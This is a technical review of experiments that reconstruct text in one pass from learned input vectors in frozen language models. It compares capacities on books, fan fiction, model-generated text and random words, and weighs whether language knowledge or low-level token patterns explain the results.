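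In the main capacity experiments, Llama-3.2-1B reconstructed up to 362 tokens of book text when each passage had its own m, but only 181 when the passages shared one. Sharing leaves 2,048 adjustable numbers per text instead of 4,096, which might account for the whole drop. Too few restarts could also be responsible, because these experiments used the same m for every restart, so a new starting point for e could not make up for a poor m. The sharing test reached 256 tokens with a shared m, apparently on the same model, which suggests that restarts explain at least part of the gap.

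### What each vector might do

Mezentsev and Oseledets offer several conjectures about the roles of e and m. When e is shared across texts, they compare it to a soft prompt that would act as an instruction to decode different pieces of the information in m at different positions.

If texts share m, the researchers compare m to the mask tokens that some faster generation methods add to the end of an input. A mask token is a placeholder for a word the model has not yet filled in. In this case, e would hold the text and each copy of m would mark a place for one token. Mask-token methods need special training or several passes, but here the model is frozen and runs once.

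These analogies fit the sharing test, but they don't explain how the decoding works. In the preprint, Mezentsev and Oseledets write that "the precise nature of the role differentiation remains unclear".

Their third conjecture involves attention sinks. Language models often give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. Gu and colleagues find that this token mostly absorbs spare attention and contributes little to the weighted average, because its value vector is small. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they found that 99% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average when the input was natural text. The figure was 91% for random tokens and zero for one token repeated.

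Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model may need one proto-token as a sink before it can decode the information in the other. A repeated vector would provide no sink, but it would fail the arrangement test anyway, because identical internal states force identical predictions. The conjecture is a more plausible explanation for the poor result for e e m m, though a failed search could also explain it.

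The sharing test makes it doubtful that one vector stores the text while the other serves only as an attention sink. Sinks usually form at the first position, where e is, but when texts share m, e has to hold everything specific to each text, so it can't be an empty sink. A vector may be able to do both jobs. Tarasov and colleagues found that in token-by-token reconstruction, the memory vector receives 20% to 60% of the attention in the model's intermediate layers, even though it is the only learned store of information about the text.

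Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, examined attention in the one-pass method itself, using the same arrangement on Llama-3.2-1B. Attention to e was usually strongest at early positions and tended to fade later, with differences between layers and heads. Some fading is expected, because position 1 can attend only to e, while position 200 can also attend to 199 copies of m. They plotted the attention but did not block it to see whether reconstruction would fail, so their result doesn't show whether the model needs e as a sink.

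A theorem about repeated tokens suggests that the fading may also limit how long a text can be. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) considers a fixed opening followed by more and more copies of one token. It proves that the internal state at the last position approaches the state the token would have if it were the whole input. For proto-tokens, this would mean that e gradually loses its influence and neighbouring positions become hard to tell apart. In the equal-weight example, e's share of attention differs by 1/6 between positions 2 and 3, but by only about 1/40,000 between positions 200 and 201.

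Yona and colleagues confirmed the effect in the first attention layer of Llama 2 with ordinary words repeated up to 500 times. They did not test learned vectors like e and m, which the search can optimize to keep the positions distinct for as long as possible. The theorem covers the limit as the number of copies grows, so it doesn't predict the length at which one-pass reconstruction should fail.

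## Does one-pass reconstruction work equally well on natural, generated and random text?

In the Llama 3 models, one-pass reconstruction works equally well on books, fan fiction and the models' own text, and less well on random words. Mezentsev and Oseledets ran the search on text openings of 18 lengths between 4 and 1,448 tokens. The table gives the token capacity when every text has its own e and m, with the total surprisal of the reconstructed text in brackets.

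| Model | Books | Fan fiction | Model's own text | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 128 (388) | 128 (359) | 128 (354) | 90 (508) |
| Pythia-410M | 167 (409) | 128 (395) | 181 (379) | 92 (377) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 (298) | 131 (261) | 128 (278) | 90 (471) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 362 (994) | 362 (1,108) | 362 (927) | 256 (1,551) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 (1,346) | 512 (1,408) | 512 (1,267) | 362 (2,193) |
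| Llama-3.1-8B | 724 (1,660) | 724 (1,763) | 724 (1,653) | 512 (2,974) |

On their conference poster, the researchers summarize this as "All that matters is whether it is real text or random tokens." But in the Llama models, the random words that fit have 56% to 79% more total surprisal than the book text that fits.

Llama-3.1-8B has twice the capacity of Llama-3.2-1B on every text source, and its vectors have twice as many dimensions. But Pythia-1.4B has nearly the same capacity as Pythia-160M, even though its vectors have more than twice as many dimensions.

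The two numbers in a cell cover different sets of passages. The capacity is the best result for any passage, while the total surprisal seems to be an average over passages, each taken at the longest length that worked for it. For Pythia-410M, dividing the total surprisal on random words by the capacity gives 4.1 per token, compared with 5.6 for the smaller Pythia-160M and 5.2 for the larger Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-410M is unlikely to be the best of the three at predicting random words, so many of its passages probably fell well short of its 92-token capacity.

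Three of the capacities (92, 131 and 167) aren't among the lengths tested. They may be counts of correct tokens in longer passages that missed the accuracy threshold. For example, 167 correct tokens out of 181 would be an accuracy of only 92%. If they are such counts, the capacity of Pythia-410M on books is 128 tokens or less, and its apparent advantage over the other Pythia models disappears.

### Results with a shared m

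The difference between real text and random words is less consistent when all texts share one m and each has its own e.

| Model | Books | Fan fiction | Model's own text | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 45 (156) | 45 (145) | 45 (153) | 45 (248) |
| Pythia-410M | 32 (88) | 45 (82) | 32 (107) | 22 (91) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64 (156) | 45 (148) | 64 (197) | 45 (231) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 181 (457) | 181 (576) | 181 (479) | 181 (948) |
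| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 (826) | 288 (836) | 362 (789) | 256 (1,292) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 362 (832) | 362 (1,113) | 362 (772) | 256 (1,309) |

Llama-3.2-1B now reconstructs 181 tokens from every source, including random words. Llama-3.2-3B reconstructs 256 tokens from books and 256 from random words. Llama-3.1-8B is the only Llama model that still does better on all three kinds of real text than on random words.

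Llama-3.2-3B is also the only Llama model with a higher maximum for its own text than for the books, 362 tokens compared with 256. The higher maximum probably comes from a few favourable passages, because the average total surprisal of the model's own text is 5% lower than that of the books. If its own passages had typically been 41% longer, their total would almost certainly have been higher.

### How small a difference the test can detect

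From 8 tokens up, each tested length is about $\sqrt{2}$ (1.41) times the one before. A capacity of 362 means 362 tokens worked and 512 did not, so the true limit could be anywhere from 362 to 511. If two sources have the same reported capacity, the true limit of either one could therefore be up to 41% higher than the other's.

When texts have their own vectors, the drop on random words is exactly one step in all three Llama models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the true limits for books and random words could differ by 3% (365 and 355 tokens) or by a factor of two (511 and 256 tokens).

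The repetition across models narrows this down. Suppose the limits fall at unrelated places between the tested lengths, and one source has a true capacity r times that of another. For r up to $\sqrt{2}$, the chance that the test puts the two sources on different steps is

$$P = \frac{\log r}{\log \sqrt{2}}$$

If the true ratio of natural-text capacity to random-word capacity were 1.1, the chance of a one-step drop would be 27% for one model and 2% for all three. If the ratio were 1.8, capacity would usually drop by two steps, and the chance of all three models dropping exactly one step would be 3%. The true ratio is more likely to be between about 1.2 and 1.7.

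With a shared m, books may still have an advantage over random words, but a smaller one. They are one step ahead in three of the six models (Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.1-8B) and level in the others. This average lead of half a step corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2. At that ratio, a test this coarse would show no difference in about half the models, so the tie in Llama-3.2-1B is weak evidence that the advantage has disappeared there.

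### The search limit and the use of maxima

The limit of 5,000 rounds probably affects the capacities, because the search slows down sharply on longer texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average search time rises from 60 seconds at 256 tokens to 215 at 512. One round on a text twice as long should take about twice as much time, so the rest of the increase must come from extra rounds. Pythia-1.4B takes 129 seconds for 128 tokens, nearly five times as long as Llama-3.2-1B. This suggests that Pythia's flat results are due more to a slow search than to how much its vectors can hold.

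Mezentsev and Oseledets averaged these times over the text sources, so the averages don't show whether random words reach the limit sooner than novels. If so, part of the drop on random words comes from slower search.

In token-by-token reconstruction, Tarasov and colleagues raised the search limit for Pythia-1.4B from 10,000 rounds to 50,000, in runs with three modified versions of the loss, and capacity on books rose by 11% to 15%. A similar increase in the one-pass experiments would move about a third of the entries up a step. That could create or remove a gap in individual models, but it probably would not erase a drop that appears in every model, unless random words gained more than books.

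Reporting the best passage is also a problem because passages from the same source differ a lot. In token-by-token reconstruction, Kuratov and colleagues reported a capacity of 512 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B on books. Tarasov and colleagues, who lengthened each passage one token at a time, found an average of 402 tokens with a standard deviation of 85. The range within one standard deviation of the average, 317 to 487 tokens, is wider than one step in the one-pass test.

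Comparing maxima could exaggerate the advantage of books over random words and hide a small advantage of the models' own text over books, because the maximum of a more varied group tends to be further above the group's average. In the Llama models with separate vectors, the standard deviation of total surprisal at capacity is 16% to 21% of the average for books, about 10% for random words, and 10% to 13% for the models' own text. This variation comes partly from the lengths reached and partly from how predictable the passages are.

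A finer test could start from the lengths in the table, increase them by 5% at a time, and report the average limit for each source. How the test searches for the limit would also affect the result. When Tarasov and colleagues doubled the length after each success and then narrowed down the limit, they got capacities 18% to 28% lower than when they added one token at a time.

### Why the models' own text is a weak contrast

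Models do no better on their own text than on other natural text. Mezentsev and Oseledets call this surprising, but it is less so if a model's own text isn't much more predictable to it, as the total surprisals suggest. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average total surprisal at capacity is 927 for its own text and 994 for books, a difference of 7%. The difference is 6% for Llama-3.2-3B and less than 1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

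These percentages are approximate because the passages may have reached different lengths on average. But there is also a theoretical reason to expect a small difference. Temperature T changes a model's next-token probabilities q to

$$q_T(x) \propto q(x)^{1/T}$$

A temperature above 1 spreads probability towards unlikely tokens, and a temperature below 1 concentrates it on likely ones. If some other temperature gave a lower loss on the training text, training could lower the loss simply by rescaling the model's output scores. In a fully trained model, the slope of the loss with respect to temperature should therefore be zero at T = 1. Working out that slope gives the condition

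$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{text}}\left[-\log q(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log q(x)\right]$$

The left side is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next in the text. The right side is the average surprisal of tokens sampled from the model at temperature 1, given the same preceding text. So sampled and real tokens have the same average surprisal, but only if the text is like the training data and the preceding words are real. The averages can diverge over a long continuation, and a particular novel may be harder or easier to predict than the average training text, so a gap of a few per cent is unsurprising.

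If reconstruction relied fully on the model's predictions, a 7% lower surprisal would allow about 7% more tokens, or 388 instead of 362, but the next tested length is 512. By the formula above, a 7% advantage has only a 20% chance of raising the score to the next tested length. The same calculation, using each Llama model's own gap, gives about a 65% chance that all three would score the same on their own text as on books. If reconstruction relied on low-level patterns, they would tie almost every time. The observed tie therefore favours low-level patterns by odds of only about 3 to 2.

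Fan fiction has only 5% to 11% more total surprisal than books in the Llama models, which is also too small a difference for the test to detect reliably. The equal capacities for books and fan fiction rule out a large benefit from having seen the books in training, but not a small one.

Text sampled at a lower temperature would be a stronger contrast. If the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling at temperature 1 gives an average surprisal of 1.30 bits. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the average surprisal under the original model falls to 0.99 bits. Always taking the most probable token lowers it to 0.74 bits. If low-temperature passages had half the surprisal per token of a novel, full use of the model's predictions would double the token capacity, which is two steps in this test.

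Low-temperature text often repeats itself, though, and repetition is a low-level pattern that could raise the capacity on its own. A fair test would have to discard repetitive passages. It could also include shuffled copies of the remaining passages, to separate the effect of word order from that of token frequencies.

Tarasov and colleagues generated text by having Llama-3.1-8B continue the first 64 tokens of a book passage, choosing the most probable token each time. They used this text to compare the paths that the search takes, but did not report how many tokens fitted.

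### Comparison with token-by-token reconstruction

Mezentsev and Oseledets also ran token-by-token reconstruction on the same sources and plotted the total surprisal of the longest passages each method reconstructed. To match the number of vectors, they compared token-by-token reconstruction from one memory vector with one-pass reconstruction from e and a shared m, and token-by-token reconstruction from two memory vectors with one-pass reconstruction from separate e and m. On natural text, the one-pass method usually reached about half the total surprisal of the token-by-token method, and a fifth in the worst cases. On random words, they describe the two methods as very similar and sometimes identical.

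As a check, the table shows one-pass capacity as a percentage of the token-by-token capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured with one memory vector. Tokens are a safer unit for this comparison than total surprisal, because Mezentsev and Oseledets seem to have used natural logarithms. Their surprisal figures for Llama-3.2-1B on books average about 2.7 per token. SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of similar size, averages 3.6 to 4.1 bits per token on text from the same collection, or 2.5 to 2.8 nats.

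| Model | Books, shared m | Books, separate m | Random words, shared m | Random words, separate m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 71% | 57% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 50% | 56% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 46% | 32% | 65% |

The columns for a shared m are the fairer comparison because each method then has one vector per text. If the token-by-token method also had a second vector, the percentages for separate m would roughly halve, because that method's capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors.

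In a like-for-like comparison, the one-pass method reconstructs between a quarter and a third as many tokens of a book as the token-by-token method, and between a third and just over half as many random words. The gap is smaller for random words in all three models, as Mezentsev and Oseledets found, but these figures don't show that the two methods perform almost equally. Their token-by-token runs may have reached lower capacities than those of Kuratov and colleagues, but the discrepancy is hard to explain because Mezentsev and Oseledets published those results only as points on a graph.

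It makes sense that the one-pass method, which does without the preceding text, loses less on random words. In a list of random words, that text mostly helps to complete words that the tokenizer has split. Mezentsev and Oseledets estimate that generating token by token roughly doubles the "effective" information density of natural text.

The Pythia models don't follow this pattern. With a shared m, the one-pass method reaches 33% to 56% of the token-by-token capacity on books and 31% to 69% on random words. Only Pythia-160M clearly loses less on random words. With separate vectors, Pythia-160M reconstructs 128 tokens of book text in one pass, compared with 80 token by token from a single vector. The extra vector could explain this difference, and so could the slow search in the token-by-token experiments on Pythia.

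## Does the drop on random text show that language knowledge is at work?

Mezentsev and Oseledets interpret the drop on random words in two different ways. In their paper's results section, they write that the learned vectors don't store tokens directly but "encode some more high-level representations, using language modeling capabilities of LLM". In the conclusion, they write that reconstruction "does not fully leverage" those capabilities and "may instead mostly rely on low-level token patterns".

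Mezentsev and Oseledets made both statements in their first preprint, in May 2025, and kept them in the final version, published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. On their poster, they call the representation "not just token ids", but this doesn't settle the matter, because it would also be true of a code based on low-level patterns.

The two statements are compatible if the model uses some but not all of its language ability. They still differ on whether reconstruction relies mostly on language knowledge or on low-level token patterns.

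A similar disagreement exists over token-by-token reconstruction. Kuratov and colleagues conclude from the roughly constant information gain that a vector's capacity doesn't depend on language knowledge. Tarasov and colleagues cite the same finding as a sign that the model "leverages internal knowledge to complement stored information". Both can be right, because the first claim is about what the vector supplies and the second is about what the model adds. The one-pass results are harder to reconcile, because the total surprisal of the text that can be reconstructed varies.

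### The argument for higher-level representations

Mezentsev and Oseledets give this argument in a single sentence. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. If the vectors stored tokens directly, they would hold as many tokens of random words as of books.
2. They hold fewer tokens of random words.
3. So the vectors don't store tokens directly.
4. If the vectors don't store tokens directly, they encode higher-level representations, which the model decodes with its language ability.
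5. So the vectors encode higher-level representations.

The conclusion depends on step 4, which is unstated. A code that uses fewer bits for common tokens than for rare ones is a counterexample. It doesn't store tokens directly, and it would hold more tokens from a novel than from random words, but it involves no grammar or meaning.

Step 1 is also questionable because it assumes that the search works equally well on both kinds of text. Without informative input, a language model gives common tokens much higher probability than rare ones. The search may therefore need more rounds to make the model output rare words, even if the vectors store every token in the same way. Because the search is limited to 5,000 rounds, this alone could lower the capacity for random words.

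Step 2 is true of all six models when each text has its own e and m. With a shared m, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B have the same capacity for random words as for books, so there is no measured drop to explain for those two models.

### The argument for low-level patterns

In their conclusion, Mezentsev and Oseledets support the low-level interpretation by pointing out that models reconstruct no more of their own text than of other natural text. This is weak evidence, because the models' own text is only slightly more predictable than books and the tested lengths are far apart. Total surprisal, which they discuss in the results section, makes for a better argument:

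1. If reconstruction made full use of the model's predictions, the vectors would hold the same total surprisal whatever the text.
2. They hold much more total surprisal of random words than of books.
3. So reconstruction doesn't make full use of the model's predictions.
4. If reconstruction doesn't make full use of the model's predictions, it relies mostly on low-level patterns.
5. So reconstruction relies mostly on low-level patterns.

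Step 4 is the problem here too, because a process that doesn't make full use of language knowledge could still use a good deal of grammar or meaning. Mezentsev and Oseledets write that reconstruction "may" rely on low-level patterns, so they seem to regard this as a guess.

Step 1 depends on what "full use" means. Surprisal is based on the preceding text, which the model never has in a single pass. The model could have a lot of information about the passage and still be unable to predict it word by word. For example, if the vectors conveyed that a passage is about a sea voyage, the model could raise the probability of "ship" and "captain" at every position. That would take fairly high-level language knowledge, but it would save far fewer bits than seeing the previous words.

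If total surprisal isn't constant, that counts against word-by-word prediction, but not against language knowledge in general. In their results section, Mezentsev and Oseledets make only the narrower claim that likelihood under the "sequential" language model doesn't determine how much text fits.

### Testing both arguments with arithmetic

The results for Llama-3.2-1B with separate vectors allow a rough test. The book text that fits has 994 units of total surprisal in 362 tokens, or about 2.7 per token. The random words have 1,551 units in 256 tokens, or about 6.1 per token. (The units are probably nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.)

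If the vectors have a fixed budget of total surprisal, and the books show how large it is, the number of random tokens that fit should be

$$N_{\text{random}} = \frac{994}{6.06} \approx 164$$

If the vectors hold a fixed number of tokens, the result should be 362. The actual result, 256, is between the two predictions. The same calculation gives similar results for the other Llama models.

| Model | Prediction from fixed total surprisal | Prediction from fixed number of tokens | Result |
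|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 164 | 362 | 256 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 512 | 362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 286 | 724 | 512 |

The per-token figures are rough because they divide an average surprisal by a maximum length. Llama-3.2-1B's figure for random words gives a sense of the error, since it falls from 6.1 units per token to 5.2 with a shared m.

Comparing total surprisals avoids this problem. If the budget is fixed, the totals should be equal for books and random words. The wide spacing of the tested lengths could produce a difference of up to about 41%, but the totals for random words are 56%, 63% and 79% higher in the three Llama models.

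Total information gain is nearly constant when the model reconstructs text token by token and can see the preceding text, though it is far from constant otherwise. Kuratov and colleagues found that, with token-by-token reconstruction, information gain in the same three models differed by at most 7% between random words and books.

With a shared m, Llama-3.2-1B is even further from a fixed budget. A fixed budget based on the books would allow about 87 random tokens, but 181 fitted, the same number as for books. The gap is smaller in the two larger Llama models, where random words have 56% and 57% more total surprisal than books. With separate vectors, Pythia-410M is the only model whose result (92) is close to the prediction from a fixed budget (100), but its capacity figures are among the least reliable.

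### Why an intermediate result is ambiguous

A mixture of direct storage and word-by-word prediction could also produce a result between the two predictions. Suppose each token takes up a fixed amount of space c in the vectors plus its surprisal s. The capacity for a budget B would then be

$$N = \frac{B}{c + s}$$

For Llama-3.2-1B, a fixed amount of about 5.3 units per token matches both capacities. A book token would then take up about 8 units and a random one about 11. For the other two Llama models, the fixed amounts are 5.6 and 6.2 units. These values are plausible, but they aren't evidence for the formula, because it has two unknowns and there are only two capacities per model to fit them with.

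Low-level patterns could give the same result with no help from syntax or meaning. Word frequencies alone can make a large difference. According to Zipf's law, a rule of thumb for ordinary text, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. For a list of 100,000 words, the probability of the word with rank r is about

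$$p(r) \approx \frac{1}{12.1\, r}$$

An ideal code for words with these probabilities needs an average of 11.5 bits per word, compared with 16.6 bits if all 100,000 words are equally likely. A code that used only word frequencies could therefore fit about 45% more words of prose than random words into the same space. The one-pass advantage for books is 41%, though that figure counts tokens instead of words and could be quite inaccurate because of the spacing of the tested lengths.

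Repetition gives prose another advantage. A page of a novel repeats names, pronouns and punctuation marks, so the vectors have fewer different tokens to specify. Random words from such a long list rarely repeat. At about two tokens per word, a 256-token passage has about 130 words, and the chance that at least one word appears twice is only about 8%.

Common word pairs could help too, even though no position has access to the text. If one layer identifies the word at position 50 as "of", the next layer can make "the" more probable at position 51. This takes a single step that can happen at all positions at once, whereas a chain of predictions would have to run through the whole passage.

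Ordinary compression programs have no language model, but they can still use simple regularities to compress book text more than random words. In tests by Kuratov and colleagues, a compressed file of a given size held 27% more characters of book text than of random words with bz2, and 23% more with lzma. These figures are at the low end of the plausible range for the one-pass advantage, roughly 20% to 70%.

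### Random words are not random tokens

Mezentsev and Oseledets contrast real text with "random tokens" on their poster, but they drew words at random, and the model split the rarer ones into several tokens. A random word has at least 16.6 bits of surprisal on average, so if the random words have a surprisal of about 6.1 nats (8.7 bits) per token, the average word must be about 1.9 tokens long.

The pieces of a split word partly predict each other, so random words have only about half the surprisal per token that tokens drawn at random from the model's whole vocabulary would have.

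Splitting words into tokens also complicates the argument from word frequencies. At two tokens per word, a random word's 16.6 bits come to about 8.3 per token. Most words in a novel are single tokens, so the novel's 11.5 bits per word might come to 9 or 10 per token. A code based on both word frequencies and how words split would fit about as many tokens of random words as of prose, or slightly more, so word frequencies could not explain the drop.

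A cruder code, based on how common each token is but not on which pieces belong together, would need the full number of bits for every piece, so prose would keep its advantage. The one-pass method may be closer to this cruder code, because the model predicts the second piece of a word without being given the first. But it could still link neighbouring pieces through its internal states, just as it could link "of" and "the". The low-level hypothesis therefore can't predict the size of the drop unless it specifies which patterns the model uses.

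The word list, taken from the GloVe release that Kuratov and colleagues used, also has only lower-case entries, so names appear as "london" or "elizabeth". These spellings are rare in books and web pages, and the tokenizer may split some names that it would keep whole if they were capitalized. Some of the drop on random words could therefore come from odd spelling rather than the lack of sentences.

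### Controls that could separate the explanations

Neither Mezentsev and Oseledets nor Kuratov and colleagues tested text that has some of the properties of prose but not others. The table shows what each explanation predicts for one-pass reconstruction with four such texts and in a test with an untrained model.

| Control | If low-level patterns explain the advantage of books | If language knowledge explains it |
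|---|---|---|
| Book passages with the words shuffled | Nearly the same capacity as for books, apart from the loss of word pairs | Clearly lower capacity than for books |
| Random tokens with the same frequencies as in books | Much higher capacity than for random words, if frequencies matter most | Clearly lower capacity than for books |
| Grammatical nonsense | No advantage over ungrammatical text with the same word pairs | An advantage over that text, if the model uses grammar |
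| Text generated at a low temperature, without repetitive passages | About the same capacity as for books | Much higher capacity than for books |
| An untrained model | Books keep only the advantage due to repetition | Books lose their advantage |

Shuffling is the simplest of these tests, but it leaves the topic of a passage intact. A shuffled page about a sea voyage still has "ship" and "captain" in it. If shuffled passages did as well as the originals, the model would not be using grammar or word order, but it could still be using the topic. Random tokens drawn at the frequencies found in books have no topic, so comparing them with shuffled passages would help show how much topic matters. The comparison would have to allow for repetition, which would also be higher in the shuffled passages.

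A program can make grammatical nonsense, such as "the patient gravel invoiced a tenor", by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives in real sentences with random ones. This keeps the grammar but also keeps common word pairs such as "of the", so comparing the nonsense with random words would not separate their effects. A better comparison would be text generated from the frequencies of word pairs in the nonsense. That text would have the same local patterns but not the well-formed sentences.

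Text sampled at low temperature is the most direct test of word-by-word prediction, because token frequencies would not easily explain a higher capacity for such text. If the capacity stayed the same, the model could still be using its knowledge of topic or grammar, which doesn't depend on seeing the preceding words.

An untrained model has random weights and has learned neither grammar nor token frequencies, so most of the advantage of books over random text should disappear under either explanation. Testing one would mainly show how much of the advantage comes from repetition or from the search. Partly trained models would be more informative, because language models tend to learn token frequencies first, then word pairs, and more complex patterns later. Pythia includes copies of each model from many stages of training, so researchers could measure when the advantage appears. They would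 first need a better search, because the existing Pythia results probably depend more on the search than on what the vectors can hold.

### Experiments with untrained models

The closest experiment to these controls comes from a study of encryption. In *Memorization for Good*, Stevens and Su (2023) stored messages in GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. They adjusted a list of between 1,000 and 100,000 numbers, rather than an input vector, and a fixed random projection turned those numbers into changes to the model's weights. They kept adjusting the numbers until the model wrote out the message exactly, token by token, after a random prompt.

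Stevens and Su tested ten 100-token messages of each of four kinds and counted how many passes over the message the search needed. News articles needed the fewest, followed by abstracts of medical papers and then random words. GPT-2 also learned sequences of random bytes, using only 1,000 adjustable numbers and fewer than 1,000 passes. This kind of storage therefore doesn't require language knowledge, although language knowledge may make it faster.

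The medical abstracts were harder to store than the news articles, and grammar can't explain the difference because both are equally grammatical. The abstracts do have rarer words. Among the news articles and abstracts, messages with lower surprisal took fewer passes. This fits the idea that the model uses its predictions, but it doesn't separate the effect of word frequencies from that of the model's other knowledge. The random words came from a list of distinct words in Wikipedia articles, so they had the same excess of rare words as the random words in the reconstruction experiments.

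Stevens and Su also tried a version of GPT-2 with random weights. With 1,000 adjustable numbers, it could not memorize messages efficiently, while the trained GPT-2 could. Training therefore helps a model turn a short list of numbers into text, but that may have little to do with language. Training also gives a network internal states that differ usefully from one position to the next, and attention heads that can move information around, which would help with any message. Storing both news and random words in both the trained and the untrained model would separate these effects. The benefit of training would come from language knowledge if it appeared mainly with news, and from better decoding if it were equal for both kinds of text. Stevens and Su appear to have compared the two models only on news articles, which were their default messages.

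*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes a test in which the target contained no language. A small two-layer network had to memorize a randomly chosen integer for each pair of integers from 1 to 512. When training changed only the embeddings and left the other weights at their random starting values, the network memorized 5% of the associations, or 0.4 bits per trained number. When training changed all the weights, it memorized 80%, or 2.9 bits per trained number.

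So a random network can read some information out of learned vectors, though about seven times less per trained parameter than a network that adapts to the task. The comparison doesn't show how much training on language would help, because the better network was trained on the associations themselves. The comparison also involved learning a table of embeddings for many short answers, whereas the reconstruction experiments fit one or two vectors to one long text.

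### Models with most of their layers removed

In a test closer to the reconstruction experiments, Tarasov and colleagues weakened trained models instead of starting from random ones. They kept only the first 1, 2, 4 or 8 layers of five models, trained each shortened model briefly on web text to repair the damage, and measured how many tokens of a book it could reconstruct, token by token, from one memory vector. The numbers are averages over 50 passages, and a dash marks a missing result.

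| Model | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 50 | 241 | 404 | 455 | 335 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20 | 39 | 114 | 300 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 79 | 147 | 192 | 421 | 512 |
| Qwen3-8B | 119 | 180 | 304 | 625 | 774 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 184 | 400 | – | 1,438 |

A single-layer model can learn token frequencies and common word pairs, but not much about grammar or plot. It can still reproduce up to 119 tokens from one vector, so reconstructing a paragraph doesn't require the abilities of a full language model, even when the model generates text token by token.

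Tarasov and colleagues conclude that capacity rises with depth in every model family, but in their results SmolLM2-1.7B holds more with four or eight layers than with all 24. This is probably because the simple search worked poorly on the full model, which held 957 tokens with the improved search.

The loss of capacity in the shortened models has two possible causes. They are worse at predicting text, so each token has more surprisal for the vector to remove. They may also be worse at decoding the vector, so that it removes less surprisal in total. For Llama-3.1-8B, poorer prediction can't be the only cause. The vector removes about 4,391 bits of surprisal for the full model. Even if the one-layer model treated all 128,256 tokens as equally likely, its 97 tokens would have only about 1,650 bits of surprisal to remove.

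The one-layer model therefore extracts at most about 38% as much information from the vector as the full model does. Its capacity in tokens is lower by a factor of 15, of which weaker decoding accounts for a factor of at least 2.7 and poorer prediction for a factor of at most 5.6. Comparing a strong language model with a weak one, or a trained model with an untrained one, thus can't measure how much language knowledge contributes if both are tested only on book text. They must also be tested on random words, to show how much decoding ability the weaker model has lost.

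## Are predictable tokens easier to store than surprising ones?

When a model writes token by token, the search for a memory vector takes fewer rounds to add a predictable token than a surprising one. Tarasov and colleagues measured this with progressive cramming, which lengthens the target text one token at a time. At each step, the search starts from a vector that lets the model reproduce all the earlier tokens and adjusts it until the model also reproduces the new one. They compared the number of rounds this took with the new token's surprisal under the same frozen model without a memory vector, using 50 book passages and four models.

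They looked at how many rounds each token took because running totals would have been misleading. Total rounds and total surprisal both grow with every token. Even if every token took seven rounds, both totals would be higher at token 500 than at token 100 and would correlate almost perfectly.

Most tokens take only a few rounds, but some take hundreds. To stop these extremes from dominating the result, Tarasov and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only how the tokens rank by surprise and by number of rounds. It is 1 if the more surprising of any two tokens always takes more rounds, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

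| Model | Tokens compared | Rank correlation (95% interval) | With position controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71,778 | 0.59 (0.55–0.63) | 0.61 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 21,419 | 0.56 (0.54–0.59) | 0.66 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 16,654 | 0.53 (0.51–0.55) | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10,579 | 0.44 (0.38–0.49) | 0.49 |

The correlation is positive in every passage for all four models. Tokens from the same passage aren't independent, so the intervals come from resampling whole passages.

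The last column removes any trend that the number of rounds and surprisal share with position in the passage. Surprisal is almost unrelated to position (the correlation is about −0.1), so the higher figures in this column suggest that later tokens tend to take more rounds however surprising they are. That would make sense, because more earlier predictions have to stay correct while the vector changes.

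### How much the correlation explains

Tarasov and colleagues write that the difficulty of storing a token is "governed by" how much new information it carries. This is too strong for correlations of 0.44 to 0.59, which mean that surprisal accounts for 19% to 35% of the variation when tokens are ranked by difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that the relationship is moderate and that repeated text, interactions between tokens and the difficulty of the search also matter.

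A simple division into free and costly tokens could produce correlations this high. If the model would have predicted a token correctly anyway, the search has little or nothing to do. The results of Kuratov and colleagues suggest that this is true of very roughly 30% of book tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose that these are the tokens with the lowest surprisal, that they cost nothing, and that surprisal makes no difference to the cost of the rest. If f is the share of free tokens, the rank correlation would be

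$$\rho = \frac{3f(1-f)}{\sqrt{1-f^3}} \approx 0.64 \quad \text{for } f = 0.3$$

This correlation is already higher than any correlation measured before adjusting for position. The results therefore don't show that a token with 12 bits of surprisal is harder to store than one with 6 bits. To find out, you would have to calculate the correlation only for tokens that the model gets wrong without the vector.

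Either way, the model's predictions make the search easier, which is hard to reconcile with direct storage. But a crude list of corrections would also leave out the tokens that the model predicts correctly by itself.

Rounds also measure how much work the search takes, not how much space a token takes up in the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues added 128 tokens at a time instead of one, SmolLM2-1.7B reached the same average capacity of 335 tokens in 36% fewer rounds.

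The effort needed to store each token can still limit capacity if the search runs out of rounds. Llama-3.1-8B used an average of 9,981 of its 10,000 rounds to store about 1,420 tokens, or about seven rounds per token. If surprising tokens take more rounds, fewer of them can be stored before the search ends, which could explain part of the drop on random words.

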